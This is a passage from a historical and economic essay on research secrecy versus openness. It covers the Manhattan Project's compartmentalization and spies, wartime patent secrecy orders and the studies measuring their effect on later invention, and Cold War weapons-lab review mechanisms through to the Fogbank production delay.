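Twenty-five years later, in Weiner's interview *Edward Condon* (1968), Condon gave a longer list of reasons. Westinghouse had wanted him back for its radar work, which was already contributing to the war when the bomb was still a gamble. Los Alamos was short of water and power. Orders for equipment had to go through an office in Los Angeles, which caused delays. Groves wanted scientists to accept Army commissions, and Condon did not want to live under military discipline. There was no high school for his daughter, and he understood Groves to be demanding that everyone stay inside the fence until six months after the war. He said no single reason had been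 decisive.

His memory was not perfect. In the same interview he admitted having believed for years that he had written the laboratory's introductory handbook, until he obtained a copy and found that he had only written up another physicist's lectures. But his next job supports the longer list. That September he joined the project's laboratory at Berkeley and stayed until early 1945. Berkeley was also very secretive, but it had schools, and Westinghouse was building equipment for the work there and no longer objected. His departure from Los Alamos is therefore weaker evidence against compartmentalization than his letter alone would suggest. It did leave the laboratory without a deputy director when it needed one. The reviewing committee recommended in May that Oppenheimer appoint one, but he could not fill the post at the time.

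### The 1944 reorganization

The best test of the open laboratory came in the summer of 1944. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a fairly simple way of setting off a bomb, but Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from the production reactors at Hanford would not work with that method. The alternative was implosion, a much harder method that the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been studying with a small group since 1943. Unless implosion worked, Hanford's plutonium would be useless for a wartime bomb.

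Nuclear physicists could not solve this problem without experts in explosives, fluid motion, electronics and metals. In August Oppenheimer replaced the four technical divisions with seven divisions. Robert Bacher, who had run experimental physics, took over a new division for the physics of the weapon, and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who knew explosives, took over a new explosives division. Hans Bethe's theorists did calculations for both, and the chemists and metallurgists supplied the materials.

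Openness probably made this change easier. A physicist who moved to implosion had been free to hear about it for a year and did not need new approval to learn what the new colleagues were doing. Under strict compartments, security officers would have had to approve access for each person who changed divisions, just when the laboratory had the least time to spare. This is an inference from how compartments work; nobody measured how much time the laboratory saved.

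Most of the contributions that Hawkins describes in detail came from a few visitors with wide access. The laboratory's nuclear physicists had little experience with fluid motion, and their early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical. Hawkins credits most of their physical understanding of the subject to discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert, and John von Neumann, an American mathematician. Niels Bohr, who first came in December 1943, noticed that the staff had been so busy with small production problems that they had neglected the fission process itself, and he prompted new experiments that cleared up several questions. He also reopened the choice of method for the bomb, and the discussion confirmed that the laboratory had chosen correctly.

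These three did the work of cross-compartment reviewers. A strict need-to-know system could also have admitted them, if somebody had recognized that the laboratory needed them. Their work is good evidence that a few experts should see the work of different groups, but it does not prove that hundreds of people should.

The MIT historian David Kaiser went further, saying in the museum's program that the project "simply could not succeed" without the colloquium. He and the two veterans plausibly describe how it helped, but they do not name a problem it solved. Goldberg's caution about crediting the scientists also applies to their meetings.

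The history of implosion counts against the strongest claims for openness, because free discussion did not make people take the idea seriously. Everyone on the scientific staff could discuss Neddermeyer's idea from the start, but it remained a small program until von Neumann took an interest in the autumn of 1943, and it became the main program only when the alternative failed.

The German mistake over graphite gives some support to the general principle. In the museum's program, the historian Alex Wellerstein explained that American physicists had worked with chemists and industrial engineers, while the Germans had not. The Americans learned that impurities such as boron were spoiling the graphite. But this happened before Los Alamos opened, and the German specialists were kept apart by disorganization and, according to one veteran, the physicists' low opinion of chemists. The case shows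 the value of combining disciplines, which was only part of Oppenheimer's policy.

### What the spies could reach

Four men at Los Alamos are known to have spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee who came with the British scientists in August 1944. Theodore Hall had studied physics at Harvard and was 18 when he arrived. David Greenglass was an Army machinist and the brother-in-law of Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy ring in New York. Oscar Seborer was an Army technician trained in electrical engineering, and he was not publicly known as a spy until historians identified him in 2019.

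George Koval is a useful comparison because he never worked at Los Alamos. Soviet military intelligence had trained Koval, an American-born chemist. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944 to monitor radiation. In 1945 it moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium, another material the bomb needed.

| Spy | What his job showed him | Could he attend the colloquium? |
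|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Theoretical work on implosion | Yes |
| Hall | Experiments on implosion | Yes |
| Greenglass | Parts he helped make, and shop talk | No |
| Seborer | Electronics for the weapon | Unclear |
| Koval | Production buildings at Oak Ridge and Dayton | No, he worked elsewhere |

The Los Alamos cases alone cannot separate the effect of access to the colloquium from the effect of scientific skill. Fuchs and Hall, the two spies who could certainly attend, are also usually thought to have done the most damage. But Los Alamos admitted people to the colloquium because of their scientific training, which also helped a spy understand what he heard. Greenglass had less access than Hall and less ability to use it. His sketches were crude, and attending the colloquium would not have given him a physicist's training.

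Fuchs learned much of what he gave away through his own assigned work. When his arrest became public in 1950, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whom Shapin quotes, said that Fuchs "was not on the edge of things, he was in the middle". His group was doing calculations for implosion, and he could not have done his job without knowing about it, however strict the security. Compartmentalization would have kept other groups' results and the overall picture from him, but he would still have had much of the design information that made him so valuable to Moscow.

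The best evidence that compartments limited Fuchs comes from his earlier career. Before Los Alamos, he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the K-25 method, and passed information about it to the Soviets. After his confession, he told Michael Perrin, a British atomic energy official, that he had not understood the scale of the American program or the importance of plutonium until he got to Los Alamos. He was just as skilled and willing to spy in New York, but his narrower job gave him much less to pass on. Part of the change came from his new assignment, however, and it is impossible to say how much was due to open discussion.

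Shapin writes that Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, which took place at Hanford. The project's rules kept reactor information from Los Alamos, and the barrier that frustrated scientists there also seems to have limited what spies could learn.

Hall's case is more troubling for Oppenheimer's policy. He was among the most junior scientists in the laboratory, so his rank gave him no special access, and a strict system would have confined him to his own experiments. At Los Alamos he could learn about the whole weapon, and Soviet scientists could compare his reports with those from Fuchs. A spy's information is more useful when an independent source confirms it, and sharing the same information with hundreds of people makes that confirmation easier to get.

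Koval's case shows that compartmentalization has gaps. Radiation crosses the boundaries between compartments, so even a heavily compartmented site needs someone who can enter many buildings to measure it. Koval had that job and the training to understand what he saw. In 2007 the Russian government posthumously gave him its highest honorary title. Most of what historians know about his reports comes from Russian accounts, which may exaggerate, so it is hard to rank him against Fuchs or Hall.

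These cases suggest that a spy's assignment and skill mattered more than his right to attend general discussions. Open access probably added most to the losses through Hall and less to those through Fuchs. It made little difference to the losses through Greenglass and none to those through Koval.

Some of Fuchs's access came from a decision separate from the bargain of 1943. When the British scientists arrived, it was unclear whether they would form their own group under their leader, James Chadwick, or join existing American ones. Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory spread them through nearly all its divisions. This gave the Americans far more help than a separate British group choosing its own problems would have. It also placed Fuchs inside the main theoretical effort, based on a British judgment that he was trustworthy.

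### Counting the leaks

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the Army's figures on security failures from the security volume of the project's official history. Agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage, and about 200 cases of suspected sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) called the espionage cases "confirmed", but the history called them only suspected.

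The leak investigations began in September 1943, and agents opened about two cases a day. Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, but agents pursued them all because, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, any one of them might have been a sign of an espionage operation. In 1943, for instance, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the energy contained in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

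The count shows that even a very secretive project leaked constantly in small ways, and that the Army was looking hard. It does not measure the harm the leaks did, because a boast in a bar and a lost blueprint each count as one case. A higher number could also mean better detection instead of worse discipline, since more agents would probably have found more leaks.

The count is also a poor measure of espionage, because spies try to avoid detection. The Army's historians believed that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, points out that they were mistaken. By the end of the war, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all passed on secrets from Los Alamos without being caught. The investigators were good at finding people who talked too much, and according to Shapin, Groves worried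 more about careless leaks than about Soviet spies.

A useful way to judge Oppenheimer's policy would be to compare the number of leaks per person, and their seriousness, at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The published totals do not allow this comparison because they cover the whole project.

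## Secret patents in the Second World War

Arguments about what harm compartmentalization did in the Manhattan Project depend on memoirs and a few incidents with known dates, because nobody can rerun the project without it. The US Patent Office left much more evidence. During the war it ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, and at the end of November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Economists can therefore compare thousands of secret inventions with similar public ones and count how often later inventors built on each.

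### How the orders worked

Normally an inventor gets a temporary monopoly on an invention in return for publishing its details. Congress authorized secrecy orders, which suspended this exchange, on 1 July 1940, reviving a program from the end of the First World War. The Patent Office could forbid an inventor to disclose an invention and withhold the patent for as long as publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could offer their work to the government and seek payment later, but they could not appeal.

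Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructed the procedure from government archives. Patent examiners picked out applications that seemed related to defense and passed them to technical staff from four wartime agencies, including Vannevar Bush's research office. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but lifting it required all four to agree and took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in force.

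By mid-June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. They were concentrated in a few fields, several of which had obvious commercial uses.

| Field | Share of applications under secrecy orders, 1939–1945 | Highest share in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions | 75% | 91% |
| Cryptography | 45% | 71% |
| Radar | 38% | 61% |
| Acoustic systems | 30% | 56% |
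| Synthetic resins and rubber | 29% | 62% |
| Hydrocarbon chemistry | 26% | 52% |

The program ended abruptly. On 30 August 1945 a new patent commissioner called the agencies together and gave them 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret. Secrecy orders on all other inventions lapsed on 30 November. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

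### What happened to later inventions

Gross used nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. In agency records he found 8,475 applications that had been secret, about three-quarters of the likely total, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. His comparison group included 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but not made secret. He excluded Manhattan Project patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

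He measured later invention mainly by citations, the references in a patent to earlier related patents. At the time, patent examiners chose most of these references, so a citation shows that two inventions were close, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

Officials had picked out important inventions to keep secret, and these patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple citation count would therefore make secrecy look beneficial, so Gross compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while secrecy for one filed in the spring of 1945 ended within months. If secrecy discouraged later work, the early secret patents should have received fewer citations than the late ones, relative to public patents from the same field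 and year.

Secrecy's effect on citations does not appear in the full sample, only among patents whose owners had no research contracts with Bush's office. In that group, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left public. Among patents filed in 1945, the secret ones were more likely to be cited, a change of about 13 points. The 1940 difference is statistically weak by itself, but the change between 1940 and 1945 is not. The change is fairly modest, since 86% of all patents in the group received at least one citation.

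Two further results suggest that secrecy was the cause. Citations from an inventor's own firm, which already knew about the invention, show no such swing. The gap also comes mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it fades after that. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-up inventions but did not permanently lose knowledge of the originals.

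The contractors' patents show no loss. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to other people, especially military suppliers. They had to state the purpose and vouch for each person's reliability, much like in a need-to-know decision. Controlled sharing may therefore have prevented the damage that secrecy did elsewhere. But contractors also had a government customer and paid war work, and the study cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of permission to share.

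### What happened to the firms

Secrecy orders also seem to have driven firms out of the affected fields. Gross studied firms that had patented in a field before the war. His estimate implies that a firm with half its wartime applications in the field under secrecy orders was about 11 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than a firm with a tenth under orders, after allowing for their prewar records. The effect was almost as large in the late 1950s.

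Small firms, those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, suffered most, with a drop of about 27 points in the same comparison. The estimates for large firms and for contractors are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains the pattern, because large firms are usually quicker to switch to trade secrets and so should have shown the biggest drop. Another possible explanation is that firms whose inventions were sealed for their military value may have lost their market when the war ended in 1945. This is less likely because the effect is concentrated among firms without government research contracts, but it remains possible because a firm could sell to the military without such a contract.

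Gross also looked for delays in bringing products to market by searching du Pont's product catalogs for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

These findings do not establish the total loss to the country. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before the war and kept growing afterward, so the overall loss may have been small. Gross had no comparable fields without secrecy against which to measure it.

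### Whether the orders kept secrets

To test whether the orders worked, Gross tracked the use of 1,143 word stems in the text of public patents and in books scanned by Google. The stems had first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from public ones. That year, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade.

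This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print. It is weaker evidence that the secrecy orders kept it out, because ordinary military classification covered much of the same work. It also does not rule out espionage, because spies such as Fuchs and Hall left no trace in published books, and it does not show how much an enemy would have gained from the inventions.

### The peacetime orders

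Congress made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Orders now last one year unless an agency renews them, and inventors can appeal. The orders are also much rarer, with 1,171 issued among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had sealed and later released. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers looked instead at citations to the older, public patents on which the secret ones built. If secrecy prevented further work, these older patents should have received fewer citations, because some of that work would have cited them too.

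They matched each older patent cited by a secret invention with others from the same field and year that a public invention had cited. The matched patents had received the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order, so they had looked equally promising. The main comparison covers orders that lasted more than three years, and includes 505 older patents cited by secret inventions and 1,244 cited by public ones.

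While the orders were in force, the patents behind secret inventions received 1.35 fewer citations each. The researchers report this as a fall of about 40%, relative to the average for the whole sample. Relative to the 3.72 citations that the comparison patents received, the fall is about 36%, and a statistical method better suited to counts gives 29%. The gap had not closed five years after release. The researchers also found fewer later patents with similar wording, whether or not those patents cited the older ones.

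A check on very short secrecy orders supports the method. At that time, the government published patents only when it granted them, typically after about two years, so an order lasting less than a year hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. The researchers found no clear effect for these orders. If secret inventions tended to belong to declining lines of research, the short orders should have shown a fall too.

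Citations from Defense Department contractors fell by about 27% of their average, compared with about 72% for everyone else. The fall also varied with distance from the older patent's owner. It was about a third for inventors more than 1,000 kilometers away, but too small to distinguish from chance for those within 100 kilometers. Nearby inventors may have had other ways to learn about the invention, or may already have been working on similar problems.

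De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that the Patent Office did not print citations until February 1947, so Gross's data do not cover the years when the inventions were secret or the months just after their release. They also note that he compares long secrecy with short secrecy, whereas they compare secrecy with publication, and they question whether results from a world war, with its huge investment in military technology, apply in ordinary times. Their own estimate has a different weakness, since it depends on the older patents being equally promising in ways that citation counts cannot measure. They and Gross nevertheless agree that secrecy suppressed later inventions for some years, and that much of the missing work did not appear as soon as the secrecy ended.

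Both studies measure the effects of secrecy toward outsiders, so their relevance to compartments among insiders has to be inferred. The results give this inference some support, because the losses were smallest among people who probably had other access to the information, such as the inventor's own firm and defense contractors. A compartment would presumably impose similar losses on colleagues outside it. It excludes far fewer people than a secrecy order does, but a colleague is more likely than a stranger to have a use for the result. Neither study can show which of these differences matters more.

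### The case that secrecy helps invention

The patent studies treat lost inventions as a sacrifice made for security. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy can also produce inventions, by letting researchers test ideas that their managers would have to refuse. They focus on secrecy within an organization, especially between researchers and their superiors.

Their argument is based on a principal-agent model, a mathematical account of how one person acts on behalf of another. A researcher has an idea that needs a pilot study. Both the study and the use of the finished invention may bring blame for wasting money or harming someone. Whoever authorizes a step, the researcher or the manager, takes the full blame for it, while the other takes only a share. In an open organization the manager must authorize both steps, but in a secretive one the researcher can run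 the pilot alone and go to the manager only if it succeeds.

To illustrate how this changes the outcome with invented numbers, suppose the pilot carries 2 units of blame, putting the invention into use carries 6, and the person who did not decide takes a quarter of the blame. The pilot has a 20% chance of success, and a successful invention is worth 14 units to each person. Using the invention untested is not worthwhile.

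- In the open organization, the manager expects to gain 0.2 × (14 − 6) = 1.6 from the pilot. That is less than the 2 units of blame, so the manager refuses.
- In the secretive organization, the researcher would take only 1.5 units of blame for the finished invention. The expected gain is 0.2 × (14 − 1.5) = 2.5, which exceeds 2, so the researcher goes ahead.
- The manager who stays ignorant expects 1.6 minus a quarter of the pilot's blame, or 1.1. This is better than the zero that comes from refusing.

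Secrecy changes what the two people do, even though they want exactly the same things. This happens when *p*(*B* − *c*) < *k* < *p*(*B* − *xc*), where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the benefit, *k* and *c* are the blame from the pilot and the finished invention, and *x* is the bystander's share of *c*. The manager also has a reason not to investigate, even if investigating takes no money or effort, because a manager who learned the details would have to take full responsibility or stop the work.

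According to the model, secretive organizations should reject more ideas after testing them, but their occasional successes should be more radical. The arrangement also requires what Joseph and Poznansky call an "unscrupulous patriot", an unusual researcher who will run objectionable tests but will not recommend an invention that doesn't work.

MKULTRA, one of the two main cases used to illustrate the model, was the CIA's search for a way to control people's minds. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge in 1953 and exempted the initial $300,000 from financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of those people, an Army employee, Frank Olson, died weeks later after reportedly jumping from a hotel window. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter but did not formally reprimand him, and the experiments continued.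 After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to use.

Joseph and Poznansky treat his admission as evidence that a patriotic researcher will give up a failed idea. But a decade is a long time for a pilot study, and secrecy may have prolonged it. A senior CIA official was excluded from reviews of the work and strongly opposed it when he heard of it. If he had known about it in 1957, when he was the agency's inspector general, it might have ended about six years earlier.

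Their successful case is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. It began as an Air Force project that was classified but open to scrutiny by senior officials. The Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, would not let the team build even a mockup without his approval and refused to start serious development. Officers then planned to announce the project's cancellation and restart it covertly under the CIA. President Eisenhower apparently approved this with a note on the back of an envelope.

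CORONA supports the claim that an open manager can block a bold idea, but it fits the rest of the model poorly. The team did not run a secret pilot and win Quarles over with the results. The president knew about the satellite, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had already changed American leaders' minds about whether satellites were feasible and important. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case. The team may have needed a second sponsor with money more than it needed secrecy.

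The article also mentions psychic spying and an attempt to turn cats into listening devices, but only as examples of failed projects. It does not count how many secret projects failed for each success, or compare them with similar open ones. The examples show that secretive agencies try strange ideas, but not that they invent more for the money they spend.

The model also includes only one researcher and one manager, so it leaves out the main costs of compartments at the Manhattan Project, which were losing useful suggestions and missing colleagues' warnings. The protection it describes comes from keeping details from superiors, and scientists could have that protection while still talking freely to one another. For example, a laboratory could give its researchers a small budget for pilot studies that they don't have to explain to managers.

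## American nuclear weapons laboratories after 1945

The Manhattan Project's secrecy began as a wartime measure, but it never ended for nuclear weapons research. The bill that went to Congress in 1945 would have let officials withhold atomic information only if they had specifically classified it. According to the American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics*, the Atomic Energy Act that President Truman signed in 1946 instead made such information "born secret", meaning secret until officials chose to release it. A physicist who designed warheads could now spend a whole career without any outside scientist trying to refute the work.

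Secrecy limited open review, so the laboratories needed other ways to find mistakes. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how American scientists accepted secrecy for practical and patriotic reasons and built a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A scientist who sat on several committees could carry a warning from one group to another. The government also paid for a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos and gave clearances to university scientists who could review the work. Nobody has counted the errors these measures caught, so the evidence comes from individual episodes.

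### Secret journals and conferences

Some weapons research reached the open literature. In *Secret science* (1950), John Manley, a physicist who had helped to run Los Alamos, explained the declassification program to other physicists and described scientists as the referees in the contest between security and openness. Papers that remained classified could circulate only among people with clearances.

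The best-documented secret journal, the Pentagon's quarterly *Journal of Defense Research*, began in 1969 and printed only papers classified Confidential or Secret. It had editors and referees, like an ordinary journal. About 1,200 copies went out in 1985, some 60% to defense contractors and 34% to the Defense Department. Only about 3%, or roughly 36 copies, went to the Department of Energy's laboratories, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories.

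A Defense Science Board (1985) panel reported that referees rejected 32% of papers, accepted 48% with changes and accepted 20% as they stood. The referees were therefore screening papers, but the panel gave no example of a referee catching a scientific mistake, and referees also reject papers for being dull or badly written.

The journal fit poorly with need-to-know because it was useful for reaching people in other fields, who had no assigned task that required its contents. In October 1984 the Pentagon's director of security plans complained that its circulation violated the "spirit" of the need-to-know principle. A board that reviewed Pentagon periodicals then voted unanimously that the journal was a significant security risk and recommended closing it.

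The panel disagreed, arguing that people working on lasers are physicists and engineers who happen to be working on lasers now, and that they need to know about other areas too. The security director wrote that he had never meant his complaint to close the journal, and the deputy secretary of defense kept it open. Neither side could point to a known security violation. The panel met only once, and its members were defense scientists and engineers, so they were likely to favor a journal for people like themselves.

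In practice, officials decided need-to-know once for the journal's whole readership. Before publication, the government's technical representative on the contract had to clear each paper, knowing how widely it would circulate. Classified conferences worked the same way. This is much easier than judging each reader separately, but it works only for secrets that officials are willing to show to a thousand people. Top Secret papers never appeared in the journal, so the most closely held work did not get this kind of review.

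The method is still in use. In 2013 the American intelligence agencies started a classified journal on cybersecurity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*.

A secret journal also cannot restore contact with the rest of science. In an account hosted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, many scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said that classified work had cut them off from mainstream research. According to the account, some academics would not even send them drafts of unclassified articles.

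One remedy is to have weapons scientists do some of their research in the open. At a workshop described in the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005), Jill Trewhella argued that these scientists should compete for grants and publish in unclassified fields, so that others could test their basic ideas before the ideas were used in secret work. Another speaker, David Mao, said that university research on materials under high pressure had been of great value to defense programs, even though the universities did no classified work. Open review can expose a weak scientist or a bad theory, but reviewers cannot find mistakes in warhead designs because they never see them.

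### The laboratory at Livermore

In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Edward Teller, who thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, had campaigned for the new laboratory with the physicist Ernest Lawrence. In the historian Peter Galison's view, the conflict between security and the exchange of information bred mistrust among the people involved, and this mistrust was the underlying reason for a separate laboratory.

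Quist points out in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that often the only people who understand a secret weapon are those with a stake in building it. A rival laboratory helps address this problem. Designers at Livermore had the clearances and training to understand a Los Alamos design, and they had a reason to look for its faults. This arrangement meant paying for a second staff and a second set of buildings, and deliberately duplicating some of the work.

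Until 1992 the laboratories could also settle arguments by exploding a device. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both produced far less energy than expected, which its designers could see without a rival laboratory pointing it out. The United States has not held an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so the laboratories now rely more heavily on calculations, smaller experiments and criticism of each other's work.

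Scientists criticized the X-ray laser, but their criticism did not reach enough people. In December 1983 Livermore conducted an underground test of Excalibur, a device its designers hoped would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam that could destroy enemy missiles. Hoke recounts in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* that the test met its immediate objectives but led to controversy. Teller wrote to the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought this was badly exaggerated and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Other weapons scientists later questioned whether the instruments had measured the beam properly, and the government eventually gave up on the weapon.

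People inside the system spotted Teller's exaggeration, one of them almost immediately. Publication would have let any physicist in the country check his claim, but under secrecy a correction had to go through a director whose laboratory stood to gain from the program.

### JASON

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly from universities, who have spent part of each summer since about 1960 studying problems for the government. Its members hold clearances and choose their own successors. They go back to their universities after the summer, so their careers do not depend on a weapons laboratory. An agency asks a question, laboratory staff brief the group, and the members write a report.

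Two of JASON's nuclear studies were clearly useful. In 1995 the group concluded that the United States did not need small nuclear tests to keep its existing weapons reliable. Some officials had wanted to keep such tests, but President Clinton decided to seek a complete ban. In 2006 JASON reviewed research by Los Alamos and Livermore on how plutonium ages, and agreed that most types of plutonium core would last at least a century. This second study mainly confirmed the laboratories' findings, which is still useful when nobody else can check them.

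JASON has also been wrong. In 1966 its members proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to stop North Vietnam from moving troops and supplies south. The military built a version, and the supplies kept moving. The members were excellent physicists, but knowing how sensors work was not enough to predict how an army would respond to them.

JASON's independence has limits too. It mostly answers questions that agencies ask, so it can easily miss an error that nobody has thought to ask about. It also depends on contracts that its clients can end. The Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, and JASON continued because the nuclear weapons agency gave it another. JASON's reviewers are therefore more independent than an agency's employees, but less independent than a stranger reading a journal.

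### The Seitz task force

In 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, asked nine scientists and engineers whether this secrecy was worthwhile. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired the group. The other members were Teller, Alexander Flax, William McMillan, William McLean, Marshall Rosenbluth, Jack Ruina, Robert Sproull and Gerald Tape. Nearly all had made careers in secret work. McLean had invented the Sidewinder missile, Flax had run the spy satellite agency, and Ruina and Sproull had both directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Tape, who helped write the report, also forwarded it as chairman of the full board.

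A Defense Science Board task force (1970) called for "major surgery" on the classification system. Some members thought the country would gain in the long run from complete openness, though they agreed that nobody would accept it at the time.

In its summary, the task force wrote that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to expect others to learn it in as little as one. Later in the report, the members gave a fuller and milder estimate. They guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. They did not derive either number from a sample of secrets, but cited how quickly the Soviet Union learned about the wartime bomb and how little time Britain and China took to develop hydrogen weapons. These best-known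 figures call for some caution because the cases behind them are famous failures of secrecy, and secrets that hold attract less notice. German physicists, for example, apparently went through the whole war without learning the American measurements on graphite.

The task force also thought the government could reduce the volume of classified technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent" by classifying less of it and for shorter periods. *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, a later list of secrecy inquiries, shortens this to a claim that "perhaps 90 percent" of such classification could be eliminated, omitting "as much as" and the shorter periods.

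The task force suggested limits of one to five years on how long information stayed secret. It did not calculate their effect, but a rough estimate is possible. Much of the technical information classified Top Secret at the time became public after 12 years (3 + 3 + 6). If the number of new secrets each year stays the same, the number in force is proportional to how long each one lasts.

| Time limit on each secret | Secrets left in force, with no other change | Share of today's new secrets officials could still create and reach a 90% cut |
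|---|---|---|
| 12 years (old rule) | 100% | 10% |
| 5 years | 42% | 24% |
| 3 years | 25% | 40% |
| 1 year | 8% | all of them |

The task force's own proposals could therefore have produced the 90% figure, but at the five-year limit officials would also have had to stop classifying about three-quarters of the material they classified. The members wanted something close to that, and would have left basic research and most early development open while keeping secrecy mainly for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques.

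The task force was especially doubtful about special access programs. In the Second World War most of the best scientists had worked full-time on defense, so even a restricted program could find a good range of people. By 1970 most of the best scientists had little to do with the military, and a short access list was more likely to leave out someone useful. The task force examined one such program, a laser project called Eighth Card, and decided that it should never have been a special access program.

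One member of the task force predicted that if the recruitment trend continued for another decade, American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre". The task force blamed isolation and said that scientists doing secret work were less accountable to their peers. However, it had no hiring figures, and the Vietnam War was also driving academics away from military work. Secret laboratories also had attractions for scientists. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that the best weapons scientists would leave if they could no longer test weapons.

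The government took little of this advice. In 1972 President Nixon shortened the standard period for releasing Top Secret documents to ten years, but this was still twice the task force's upper limit, and he had other reasons to act, including the uproar over the Pentagon Papers. In 1985 another Pentagon commission found that classification decisions received "little scrutiny" and again proposed a five-year limit, this time on keeping classified documents that lacked permanent value. Galison estimated in *Removing Knowledge* that there were probably far more classified pages than the 7.5 billion pages in the Library of Congress. His estimate covers diplomacy and intelligence as well as technology, so it does not directly test the 90% proposal, but it suggests that no drastic cut took place. Special access programs also survived. Based on The War Zone's figures, most of the Pentagon's now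 appear to involve developing and buying technology, where the task force thought such programs did the most harm.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and later struggled to make it again for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. People often cite the episode as a case of secrecy causing a government to forget how to make something.

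The main public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the warheads, planned to finish the first refurbished W76 in September 2007 but finished it in September 2008, at an extra cost of $69 million. The agency spent $22 million on fixing the production of Fogbank, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant in Texas ready while it had no refurbished warheads to assemble. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* describes the agency finding a workable way to make Fogbank after spending an additional $69 million, but less than a third of that money went toward fixing its production.

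GAO gave several reasons for the trouble, and secrecy was not one of them.

| Cause | What happened | Possible link to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost records | Staff in the 1980s kept few records of the process | Weak, since a safe can hold complete records |
| Retirements | Almost all the production experts had left | Indirect, since no outside industry made Fogbank |
| Closed plant | Production ended in the 1990s and only a small pilot plant survived | None reported |
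| Late new plant | It opened about a year late after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules | None reported |
| Neglected backups | Pilot work stopped for lack of money, and the agency put off a substitute until 2007 | None reported |

The plant's late opening was the most important cause of the delay. The agency had allowed two years to relearn the process and lost one of them before the plant opened. GAO noted that this lost year matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. Each cause's share of the delay is hard to isolate, though, because the causes depended on each other. One year might have been enough with good records and experienced staff, and poor records might not have delayed the warhead at all if the plant had opened on time.

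In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency insisted that it "did not lose the recipe" and blamed the plant's closure and the retirements. This is difficult to reconcile with GAO's finding that the agency had recognized, when it planned the work, that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. Neither the agency nor GAO blamed secrecy.

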